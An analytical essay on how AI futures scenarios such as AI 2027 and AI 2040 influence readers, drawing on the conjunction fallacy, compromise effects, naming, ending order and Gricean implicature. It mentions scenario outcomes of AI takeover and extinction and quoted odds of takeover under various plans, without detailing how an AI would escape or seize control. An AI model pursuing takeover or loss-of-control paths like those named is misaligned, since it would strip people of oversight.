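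Tversky and Kahneman's closest experiment to an AI scenario took place at a forecasting congress in July 1982. According to the essay *Conjunction Fallacy*, 115 professional analysts from industry, universities and research institutes each estimated the probability of one of two statements. One group's statement was that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group's statement combined the same suspension with a Russian invasion of Poland. The second group gave higher probabilities, although every future that fits its statement also fits the first group's.

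The invasion supplied a reason for the break in relations, and scenario writers often supply such reasons. A reader may doubt that the United States and China would sign a treaty on AI, then find it believable after reading about the inspectors, the missing chips and the incident that frightened both countries. Some of that change is legitimate, because the reader may have learned that a treaty is easier to enforce than they thought. But a treaty reached in this particular way must still be less likely than a treaty reached in any way.

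Each analyst saw only one statement. Someone shown both together is more likely to notice that one contains the other. Similarly, a reader of *AI 2027* who reads both endings can see how much depends on details the writers chose, but someone who sees only one ending in a video can't make that comparison.

Critics have disputed how deep-rooted the fallacy is. Collins, in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, reviews the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer's argument that many such biases disappear when researchers ask about frequencies instead of probabilities. Collins sympathises with Gigerenzer's way of thinking but much less with his attempt to discredit the original findings. Another objection is that people use the word "probability" loosely. Tversky and Kahneman answered this with an experiment in which participants bet on sequences of coloured dice rolls to win $25. Many chose a longer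 sequence over a shorter one contained within it, even though the shorter one gave them a better chance of winning.

Writers could state the odds as frequencies on the first page of a scenario: "Of 100 futures that reach this vote, we expect about 40 to involve a slowdown, and perhaps one or two to follow this story closely." These numbers are invented, but writers could substitute their own estimates.

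Fischhoff and colleagues found that adding detail to the fault tree, on all or some of its branches, changed people's judgments only slightly. Detail may have mattered less there than in the example of an invasion followed by a diplomatic break because a list of ways for a battery to fail is less of a story. So the length of Plan A probably matters less than whether its events seem to cause one another. *AI 2040* is strongest in that respect, since its supplements exist largely to explain why each step would lead to the next.

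### The middle option and the advice against three

Itamar Simonson reported in *Choice Based on Reasons* (1989) that a product tends to gain buyers when it becomes the middle option in a set. The effect was stronger among people who expected to justify their choice to others, presumably because a compromise is easier to defend. Officials choosing between AI policies nearly always have to justify their choice, so they may be especially prone to this effect.

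In *AI 2040*, Plan S, a worldwide halt, makes Plan A a middle option between stopping and racing. If Plan S were left out, Plan A's deal to delay superintelligence by a decade would be the most drastic choice. The authors take Plan S seriously, so there is no reason to think they included it as a decoy, but it could still make Plan A more appealing. In *AI 2027*, the chief executive's proposal to keep going with extra monitoring has a similar appeal to a committee that has heard two more extreme proposals.

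Scenario planners have long worried about the middle scenario, though for a different reason. Pierre Wack, who led scenario work at Shell, warned in *Scenarios: Shooting the Rapids* (1985) against three scenarios that differ along a single dimension, because managers will take the middle one as the forecast. He preferred "one plus two", which starts with the future people already expect and explains why it is fragile, then presents two different ways of seeing the world. Peter Schwartz, who later held the same job at Shell, repeats the warning about three scenarios in *The Art of the Long View* (1991). Sets of two or four avoid the problem because they have no middle scenario, though two can easily become a good one and a bad one.

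Simonson's result makes Wack and Schwartz's warning plausible but does not test it, because he studied what people choose to buy and they were worried about what managers believe will happen. A buyer can prefer the middle camera without judging how likely anything is. The partition experiments do measure belief, but they compare sets of two possibilities with sets of seven, ten or 30, and none of the possibilities is a compromise between the others.

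A simple experiment could test this directly. Researchers could give one group a story of moderate progress and a story of rapid progress, and a second group the same two stories plus one in which progress stalls. Partition dependence predicts that the second group will think moderate progress less likely, because it is now one of three stories instead of two. If the planners' warning is right, the second group will think it more likely, because it is now the middle story. With λ at 0.5, going from two stories to three would lower the estimate by about eight percentage points, so if the estimate rose anyway, the effect of being in the middle would have to be strong enough to outweigh that drop.

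The UK government's set has five scenarios but still has a middle of this kind, because "continued" progress sounds like the forecast. Wack would advise mixing the variables so that no scenario is simply a moderate version of another. The government partly does this, since its two scenarios with continued progress differ sharply in how many people lose their jobs.

### Names

Schwartz advises planners to choose names with great care, so that they convey the logic of the story and are vivid enough for people to remember and use. This advice is meant to get people talking about the scenarios, but a writer who wants readers to judge probabilities well may need duller names, because people tend to think that things they can easily imagine or recall are more common.

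Slovic and colleagues report several studies of this tendency. Students and members of the League of Women Voters thought accidents caused about as many deaths as diseases, which actually caused about 15 times as many. They also thought homicide killed about as many people as stroke, which actually killed about 11 times as many. The two newspapers the researchers examined had similar biases, printing about three times as many articles on homicide as on deaths from disease. The judgments followed the coverage closely, even after the researchers allowed for how common each cause was. The researchers add that the influence may run both ways, since newspapers also print what their readers care about.

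They conclude that discussing an unlikely hazard may make it seem more likely, whatever the evidence shows. For example, scientists working on recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms, raised the remote risk of contamination by new organisms. They soon regretted it, because the most frightening scenarios got the widest publicity. An AI scenario named something like Hot War or Silicon Blackmail could have the same effect, and a memorable name would make the story easier to recall months later. This would help readers who had been underestimating the danger.

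A name can also imply a claim, as "business as usual" did for a high-emissions pathway. "Race" and "slowdown" name the two choices in *AI 2027*, which is more neutral than calling the endings "doom" and "hope". But "the slowdown ending" suggests that slowing down can end only one way. A title such as "a slowdown that succeeds" would remind readers that a slowdown could also fail. Names such as Loss of Control and Licensed Utopia describe outcomes, so they reveal the result but don't suggest that a particular choice guarantees it.

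The letters that name the plans in *AI 2040* imply a ranking. In ordinary English, Plan A is the first choice and Plan B is the fallback, but *AI 2040* considers Plan B much worse than Plan S. Plan S looks like an afterthought to a reader who expects alphabetical order, but a reader used to video games that grade S above A could take it for the best plan. *AI 2040* openly recommends Plan A, so a label that suggests it is the first choice does little harm. The same labels would be a poor choice for an experiment on which plan people prefer.

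Even without names, the wording of a question can change readers' answers. Slovic and colleagues describe a study in which four groups judged how deadly various illnesses and accidents were. For heart attacks, people who estimated how many victims survived for each one who died gave answers equivalent to 131 deaths per 100,000 cases. For people who were told the number of deaths and estimated the number of survivors, the equivalent was 27,477. The true figure was 16,250. Readers of the same story may therefore give different estimates if they are asked how many slowdowns would fail than if they are asked how many would succeed for each failure.

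### The last ending

The film scholar David Bordwell claims in *Film Futures* (2002) that when a film shows several alternative futures, the last one seems the least hypothetical. In *Run Lola Run*, for example, Lola has 20 minutes to find 100,000 marks and save her boyfriend, and the film shows three attempts. She dies in the first, he dies in the second, and both survive in the third. Most viewers leave feeling that the third attempt is what happened and that the others were rehearsals.

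Bordwell's claim is an interpretation of how films work, not an experimental result, and the last future usually has advantages besides its position. It is often the happiest, and the characters may seem to have learned from the earlier futures. The home video version of the comedy *Clue* shows three solutions to the same murders, and a caption even labels the third as what really happened. Viewers would believe that caption wherever it appeared, so position alone explains little about why they accept the third solution.

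Mont Fleur fits the pattern well, since Flight of the Flamingos comes last and is presented as the lesson of the other three endings. In the PDF of *AI 2027*, the slowdown ending follows the race ending. If Bordwell is right, readers of that edition should take the slowdown as the more real of the two, which is the opposite of the authors' view. Yet eWeek called a slowdown an "alternate ending", and Max Harms thought only the race ending was realistic. Two readers are too few to generalize from, and they may have used the website, but a strong effect of order should have made such reactions less common.

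The website is a better test because its readers choose which ending to open. Someone who reads the race ending and then goes back to read the slowdown finishes with people in control, while someone who reads them in the opposite order finishes with everyone dead. If the last path always seemed the least hypothetical, the same two texts would leave these readers with opposite impressions of what the authors expect. The first choice could matter more, since a reader who chooses the slowdown first may regard that ending as their own and the other as what they avoided. Many readers will also stop after one ending.

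Older books that let the reader choose the path suggest why readers often still treat the last ending they read as the real one. A child whose character falls into a pit turns back a few pages and tries again, and usually stops after reaching an ending they like. That ending seems real because the child decided to stop there. Readers of *AI 2027* can do the same by reading the slowdown ending second and stopping there with some relief. The site's owners could test how much order matters by randomizing which ending they offer first, then asking readers which one they think the authors consider more likely.

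## When a good ending amounts to a recommendation

A reader who feels some relief at the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* may also take it as advice. Whether that reading is fair depends on how the endings differ and what the authors have told readers about them.

| Case | Kind of branch | Who decides | When it splits | Endings | Labels | What the authors call it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mont Fleur | Three decisions, the last partly chance | South African political leaders | From 1992 | 4 | Three birds and Icarus | Possible futures, not blueprints |
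| Climate pathways such as RCP8.5 | Assumption | Nobody in the story | Before the start | 4 | Numbers | Inputs for climate models |
| *AI 2027* | Decision | A committee of ten | October 2027 | 2 | Race, slowdown | A forecast, not a recommendation |
| Centre for Future Generations | Assumption, then decision or chance | Governments in some pairs, nobody in others | Early 2027 to early 2030 | 10 | Mostly outcomes, such as Loss of Control | Starting points for testing policies |
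| UK government | Assumption | Nobody in the story | Before the start | 5 | Mostly conditions, such as Slow Burn | Neither predictions nor policy |
| *AI 2040* | Decision | The US government, with China's agreement for Plans A and S | 2029 | 5 | Letters | Plan A is a recommendation, its effects are predictions |

The scenarios with an obvious favourite ending (Mont Fleur, *AI 2027* and *AI 2040*) all branch on decisions. This makes sense, because authors can urge a government to sign a treaty but can't urge a training run to succeed. But a decision branch doesn't have to produce a favourite. The Centre for Future Generations branches on whether China invades or blockades Taiwan, and recommends neither.

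Only the AI Futures Project, in *AI 2040*, openly tells readers which ending to aim for. The Mont Fleur team published one ending that most people would prefer, as did Kokotajlo and colleagues, but both groups said theirs was not a blueprint or a recommendation.

*AI 2027* and *AI 2040* also give each choice only one main result. In the Centre for Future Generations' Diplomacy scenario, the same agreement between the United States and China comes before both a success and a failure, so readers can see that it guarantees neither. Six cases are too few to generalise from, especially since the same group wrote two of them and two of its members commented on a third.

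### Four things an author can endorse

Suppose a novelist writes about a man who bets his savings on a horse and wins. The novelist may be glad that the man can now pay for his daughter's operation and still think the bet was stupid. Similarly, scenario authors can endorse an outcome, the choice at the branch point, the steps that follow, or the claim that the choice makes the outcome more likely. Endorsing one of these doesn't commit them to the rest.

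| What the authors could endorse | Slowdown ending of *AI 2027* | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| The outcome | Partly, since it beats extinction but leaves power with a few people | Mostly, with reservations about the handover to AI in 2040 |
| The choice at the branch | Yes, compared with racing | Yes |
| The later steps | Some, without a list of which | The measures that carry out the plan, but not all of their effects |
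| The claim that the choice makes the outcome likelier | Apparently, but without odds in 2025 | Yes, with published odds |

Kokotajlo and colleagues had a mixed view of the slowdown outcome in *AI 2027* from the start. In their summary of the scenario, they headed the last part of that ending "OpenBrain Committee takeover", then wrote that the committee "thankfully" used its power in a way that was largely good for the world. The AI Futures Project is harsher in its introduction to *AI 2040*, and describes the two outcomes it had predicted as extinction and irreversible concentration of power. So the team itself has described the outcome much as Rodriguez and Cox do.

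The slowdown ending also makes slowing down look more effective than its authors think. Researchers in the story align Safer-2 about three months after the vote. In the July 2026 interview that Rodriguez and Cox summarise, Kokotajlo found solving alignment in three months absurd and thought it would probably take more than a year, though he thought a billion fast, aligned AI researchers might manage it in a few years.

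Lifland later estimated the chance of avoiding a takeover at 40 per cent under Plan C and 25 per cent under Plan D. The chapters on these plans end by pointing readers to the slowdown and race endings, so his estimates give a rough idea of how much the vote might matter. The gain is large, but smaller than the one shown in *AI 2027*, where one choice leads to survival and the other to extinction.

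Plan A's outcome is the hardest of the four to classify. The review *Plan A by AI 2040* observes that the story's tone suggests the handover to AI will go well, though the authors avoid calling it wise. A commenter on the forum post *What's the plan for Plan A legislation* finds such an ending "indescribably abhorrent" and would rather use the current political momentum for Plan S. But Plans A and S both need a deal with China, so people who disagree completely about 2040 could still support the same talks in 2029.

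### Why readers infer an endorsement

One forum commenter called *AI 2027* an advocacy document, whatever the team intended. The good ending had a green button and the bad one a red button, and the story was concrete enough for a particular official, such as the Vice President, to imagine carrying it out. The commenter expected officials to copy the steps that begin the slowdown branch in the team's summary, which are centralising computing power and bringing in outside oversight. Someone who reads only the summary could easily mistake the merger of OpenBrain's rivals for the slowdown itself, although the team specifically endorses only the vote.

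The philosopher H. P. Grice explained how people can suggest something without stating it. He coined the term "implicature" for this, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* defines it as meaning or suggesting one thing by saying another. Lakoff notes in *Conversational implicature* that Grice's 1975 article is the standard statement of the theory. Listeners assume that a speaker is cooperating, which includes staying relevant, giving as much information as the conversation needs and not making claims without evidence. If the speaker's words alone fall short of this, listeners look for what else the speaker must have meant.

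In an example of Grice's, a professor writes a reference for a student who wants a philosophy job, saying only that the student's English is excellent and that he attends tutorials regularly. The professor must know more than that and must know that the employer wants to hear it, so the employer concludes that the student is no good at philosophy.

Readers can reason in the same way about a scenario with one good ending. Its authors could have shown many ways for things to go well, and they know the subject better than most readers do. They would presumably have shown a better route if they knew one, so the route in the story must be the best one they know. If readers reason this way, Sergey's prediction that even people who had read the notices would see the slowdown ending as an endorsement is reasonable.

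How readers should interpret a good ending depends on what they think the story is for. In their introduction, Kokotajlo and colleagues give predictive accuracy as their goal, but they also hope to start a conversation about how to steer towards positive futures. If the story is a forecast, a cooperative forecaster would show the most probable good route, even an ugly one. If it is meant to start that conversation, readers would expect the most desirable route that could work, so the same ending can suggest either.

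The inference also assumes that the authors were able to write something better. Grice allowed for speakers who give less information than their listeners want because they lack evidence for more. The *AI 2027* team was in a similar position. It tried to write an ending closer to its ideal but gave up because it didn't feel realistic. A reader who knew this would conclude only that the slowdown ending was the best the team could make believable.

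The AI Futures Project presents Plan A as the least bad plan it knows of, so readers don't have to infer that the authors prefer it. They can still misjudge how strongly the authors endorse it. One critic asked whether handing the world over to AIs in 2040 was the best future the authors could imagine, the most realistic of the good ones, or the easiest to persuade people to aim for. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander recalls a more modest justification from Kokotajlo, that the plan is supposed to be a floor. On that view, the authors should be pleased if somebody improves on it, and voters can ask whether a politician's vision for AI ends as well as Plan A does and demand a better one if it doesn't.

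### Whether a disclaimer cancels the suggestion

Grice pointed out that speakers can cancel an implicature. The professor could add "I don't mean to suggest that he is bad at philosophy" without contradicting himself. Context can also cancel it, for example if the employer's form asks only about English and attendance. In an overview of the theory, Gergely Bottyan argues that cancellability is the only one of Grice's six characteristics of an implicature that works as a practical test.

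By this test, the recommendation in a good ending is an implicature, because authors can say "Here is how things could go well after a slowdown, but we don't recommend it" without contradicting themselves. The story doesn't literally make the recommendation, so they are entitled to disown it.

Readers may still believe it. The professor's extra sentence would leave most employers suspicious, since he still hasn't praised the student's philosophy. He would do better to explain that the form didn't ask about it. Similarly, a disclaimer is more convincing if it gives readers another explanation for what they have noticed.

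The notices in *AI 2027* partly clarify what the slowdown ending recommends. They explain that the team wrote it as the most likely way for humans to stay in control. They make clear that the ending as a whole is not a roadmap, but that the team does think the committee should slow down. They don't indicate whether the team recommends the merger or most of the other steps.

The evidence mostly suggests that the notices were not a way to promote a policy while denying it. A suspicious reader could see them that way, since writers can use implicature to mislead without lying, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. But a team that wanted deniability would hardly have written that slowing down is the better choice, and a year later the team openly published a recommendation. Even then, Kokotajlo said the goal was careful analysis rather than persuasion, as Semafor's *View* reported.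 He expected to annoy a lot of people through clumsy framing and hoped that savvier people would write a more compelling plan.

### Accurate but unwelcome forecasts

People often make conditional forecasts about things they don't want. An economist can predict that a deep recession would bring down inflation without hoping for a recession. Writers can likewise show a good outcome reached by bad means because they think those means are the likely ones.

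The characters in the slowdown ending often use bad means, so it would be odd to read everything they do as what Kokotajlo and colleagues want to happen. The government releases a superhuman AI with instructions to improve public sentiment about AI, and it runs a surveillance system that the team admits some people would call dystopian. The two main parties get equal access to the AI's campaign advice partly because committee members fear whistleblowers.

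People can also act on a forecast without sharing its aims. Another forum commenter suggested that ordinary people who accept the premises of *AI 2027* should keep investing in Nvidia, consider moving to the United States, and publicise the scenario so that politicians push for the slowdown. The first two suggestions are bets on what will happen, and only the third is meant to bring about the slowdown ending.

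This defence fits the race ending better than the slowdown ending, because the team chose the slowdown ending for its outcome. An accurate forecast of what follows a vote to slow down would have to include the failures too. Thezvi calls the slowdown ending a "hail mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football, and thinks the team made things turn out well to show that it was possible in theory.

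The difference affects what readers can learn from the story. Suppose a reader thinks slowing down has either a 0.5 or a 0.1 chance of ending well, and considers the two equally likely. If the authors had picked one future at random from all those that follow a slowdown, and it had ended well, the reader should raise the probability of the 0.5 view from 0.5 to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), or about 0.83.

But the authors set out to write a good ending, and they could have found one under either view. The ending itself should therefore not change the reader's mind, and only the reasons given along the way can. Likewise, an unhappy story picked at random would lower the probability of the 0.5 view to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.9), or about 0.36, but one that a critic wrote to show a slowdown failing would not lower it at all.

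Even if the ending were picked at random, the reader would learn only about slowing down. If racing had a 0.6 chance of ending well, slowing down would be the wrong choice on both views.

A critic could therefore write a believable story in which Plan A ends in catastrophe without refuting the plan. According to Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo already puts the chance of total catastrophe under Plan A at roughly 15 per cent and compares it to "playing Russian roulette with everyone". He recommends the plan because he thinks every alternative is worse. To change his mind, the critic would need reasons to think the risk under Plan A is much higher than he believes, or the risk under some other plan is much lower.

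Readers who infer an endorsement from the good ending of *AI 2027* are right about the vote but often wrong about the steps that follow it. A good ending amounts to recommending a choice if the authors prefer that choice and think it improves the odds. It amounts to recommending the later steps only if the authors also think those steps are worth copying, and Kokotajlo and colleagues deny this for many of them.

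### What writers could do, and what it would cost

Writers who don't want readers to take a good ending as a promise could write a second ending for the same choice. For example, a second slowdown ending for *AI 2027* could have the committee vote to slow down, but DeepCent pull ahead during the two years researchers need to solve alignment. Readers would then see how a slowdown might fail as well as how it might work.

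The AI Futures Project came close to this with its 2026 scenario about competing AIs. But that scenario changes both the strength of OpenBrain's rivals and what happens to Agent-4, so readers can't tell how much of the difference in outcome comes from each change. A second ending that kept the rivals as they were would isolate the effect of what happens to Agent-4.

A full second ending takes a lot of work to write, and a two-page version would leave out most of the steps that make a story worth reading. The extra ending could also mislead people in the other direction. Readers who are influenced by the number of endings will think a good future less likely if one ending in three is good instead of one in two, whatever the authors believe.

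Stating the odds takes much less space, since one sentence at the branch point could give the authors' estimated chance of a good outcome after each choice. If a team can make only one change, this is probably the best one, because a recommendation depends on comparing those chances. With such a sentence, readers of *AI 2027* would also have known in 2025 how much the team thought the vote would help.

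Numbers have drawbacks too. They go out of date: Kokotajlo explained on the Lawfare podcast why he had already revised his estimate of the chance that policymakers would adopt Plan A. They are also hard to keep consistent. The authors' individual estimates that Plan A happens range from 3 to 15 per cent, whereas Rodriguez and Cox give 5 to 20 per cent for Plan A "or something like it". The broader wording may explain the difference, but readers who see the two ranges without that wording may think the team has changed its mind. Kokotajlo's estimate of 15 per cent for total catastrophe is also hard to reconcile with the authors' published estimates, all of which imply at least a 19 per cent chance of an AI takeover under the plan.

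Critics can also use a team's published estimates against it. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman credits the team with honesty for publishing its low odds of adoption, and cites its estimate of a roughly 48 per cent chance that the deal would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. He then argues that a stress test can't simply assume the political change the policy depends on. He is right that the story doesn't test whether the United States would adopt Plan A. But the 48 per cent estimate covers what happens after adoption, so the team did test part of the politics and reported a discouraging result. Withholding it would have made the plan look stronger and left readers worse informed.

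Authors could put a symbol beside each major decision to show whether they recommend it, merely expect it or dislike it. In *AI 2027*, a symbol beside the merger would have addressed some readers' suspicion that the team was promoting it. For *AI 2040*, the team could base many of the symbols on its supplement about which parts are aspirational.

The marks would interrupt the story, and the co-authors would have to agree on each one. Agreement could be slow, because their estimates of the chance of avoiding takeover under Plan D range from 10 to 55 per cent. Marking only the ten or so most important decisions would limit both problems. The marks also wouldn't help people who never open the scenario. Thezvi expects this group to include most people who discuss Plan A, and expects them to reduce the plan to a few points, such as slowing down and making a deal with China.

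Labels do reach those people, so it helps if they describe the choice without implying how good it is. "Race" and "slowdown" already do this, though the red and green buttons still suggest which is better. The letters in *AI 2040* don't describe the plans. Thezvi's descriptions are more informative, such as "Coordinated Slowdown" for Plan A and "Race to ASI" (artificial superintelligence) for Plan D. But "Burn the Lead", his name for Plan C, makes it sound wasteful for a company to use its lead on safety.

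Neutral labels are usually less memorable, and they don't suit authors who want to recommend something. The AI Futures Project says it chose the name Plan A because the plan is a recommendation, and a blander name would have hidden that. Kokotajlo and colleagues didn't want to seem to recommend an ending in *AI 2027*, so they could have made both buttons the same colour. The choice would have been slightly less striking on the page, and readers would have had to open an ending to find out whether it was the good one.
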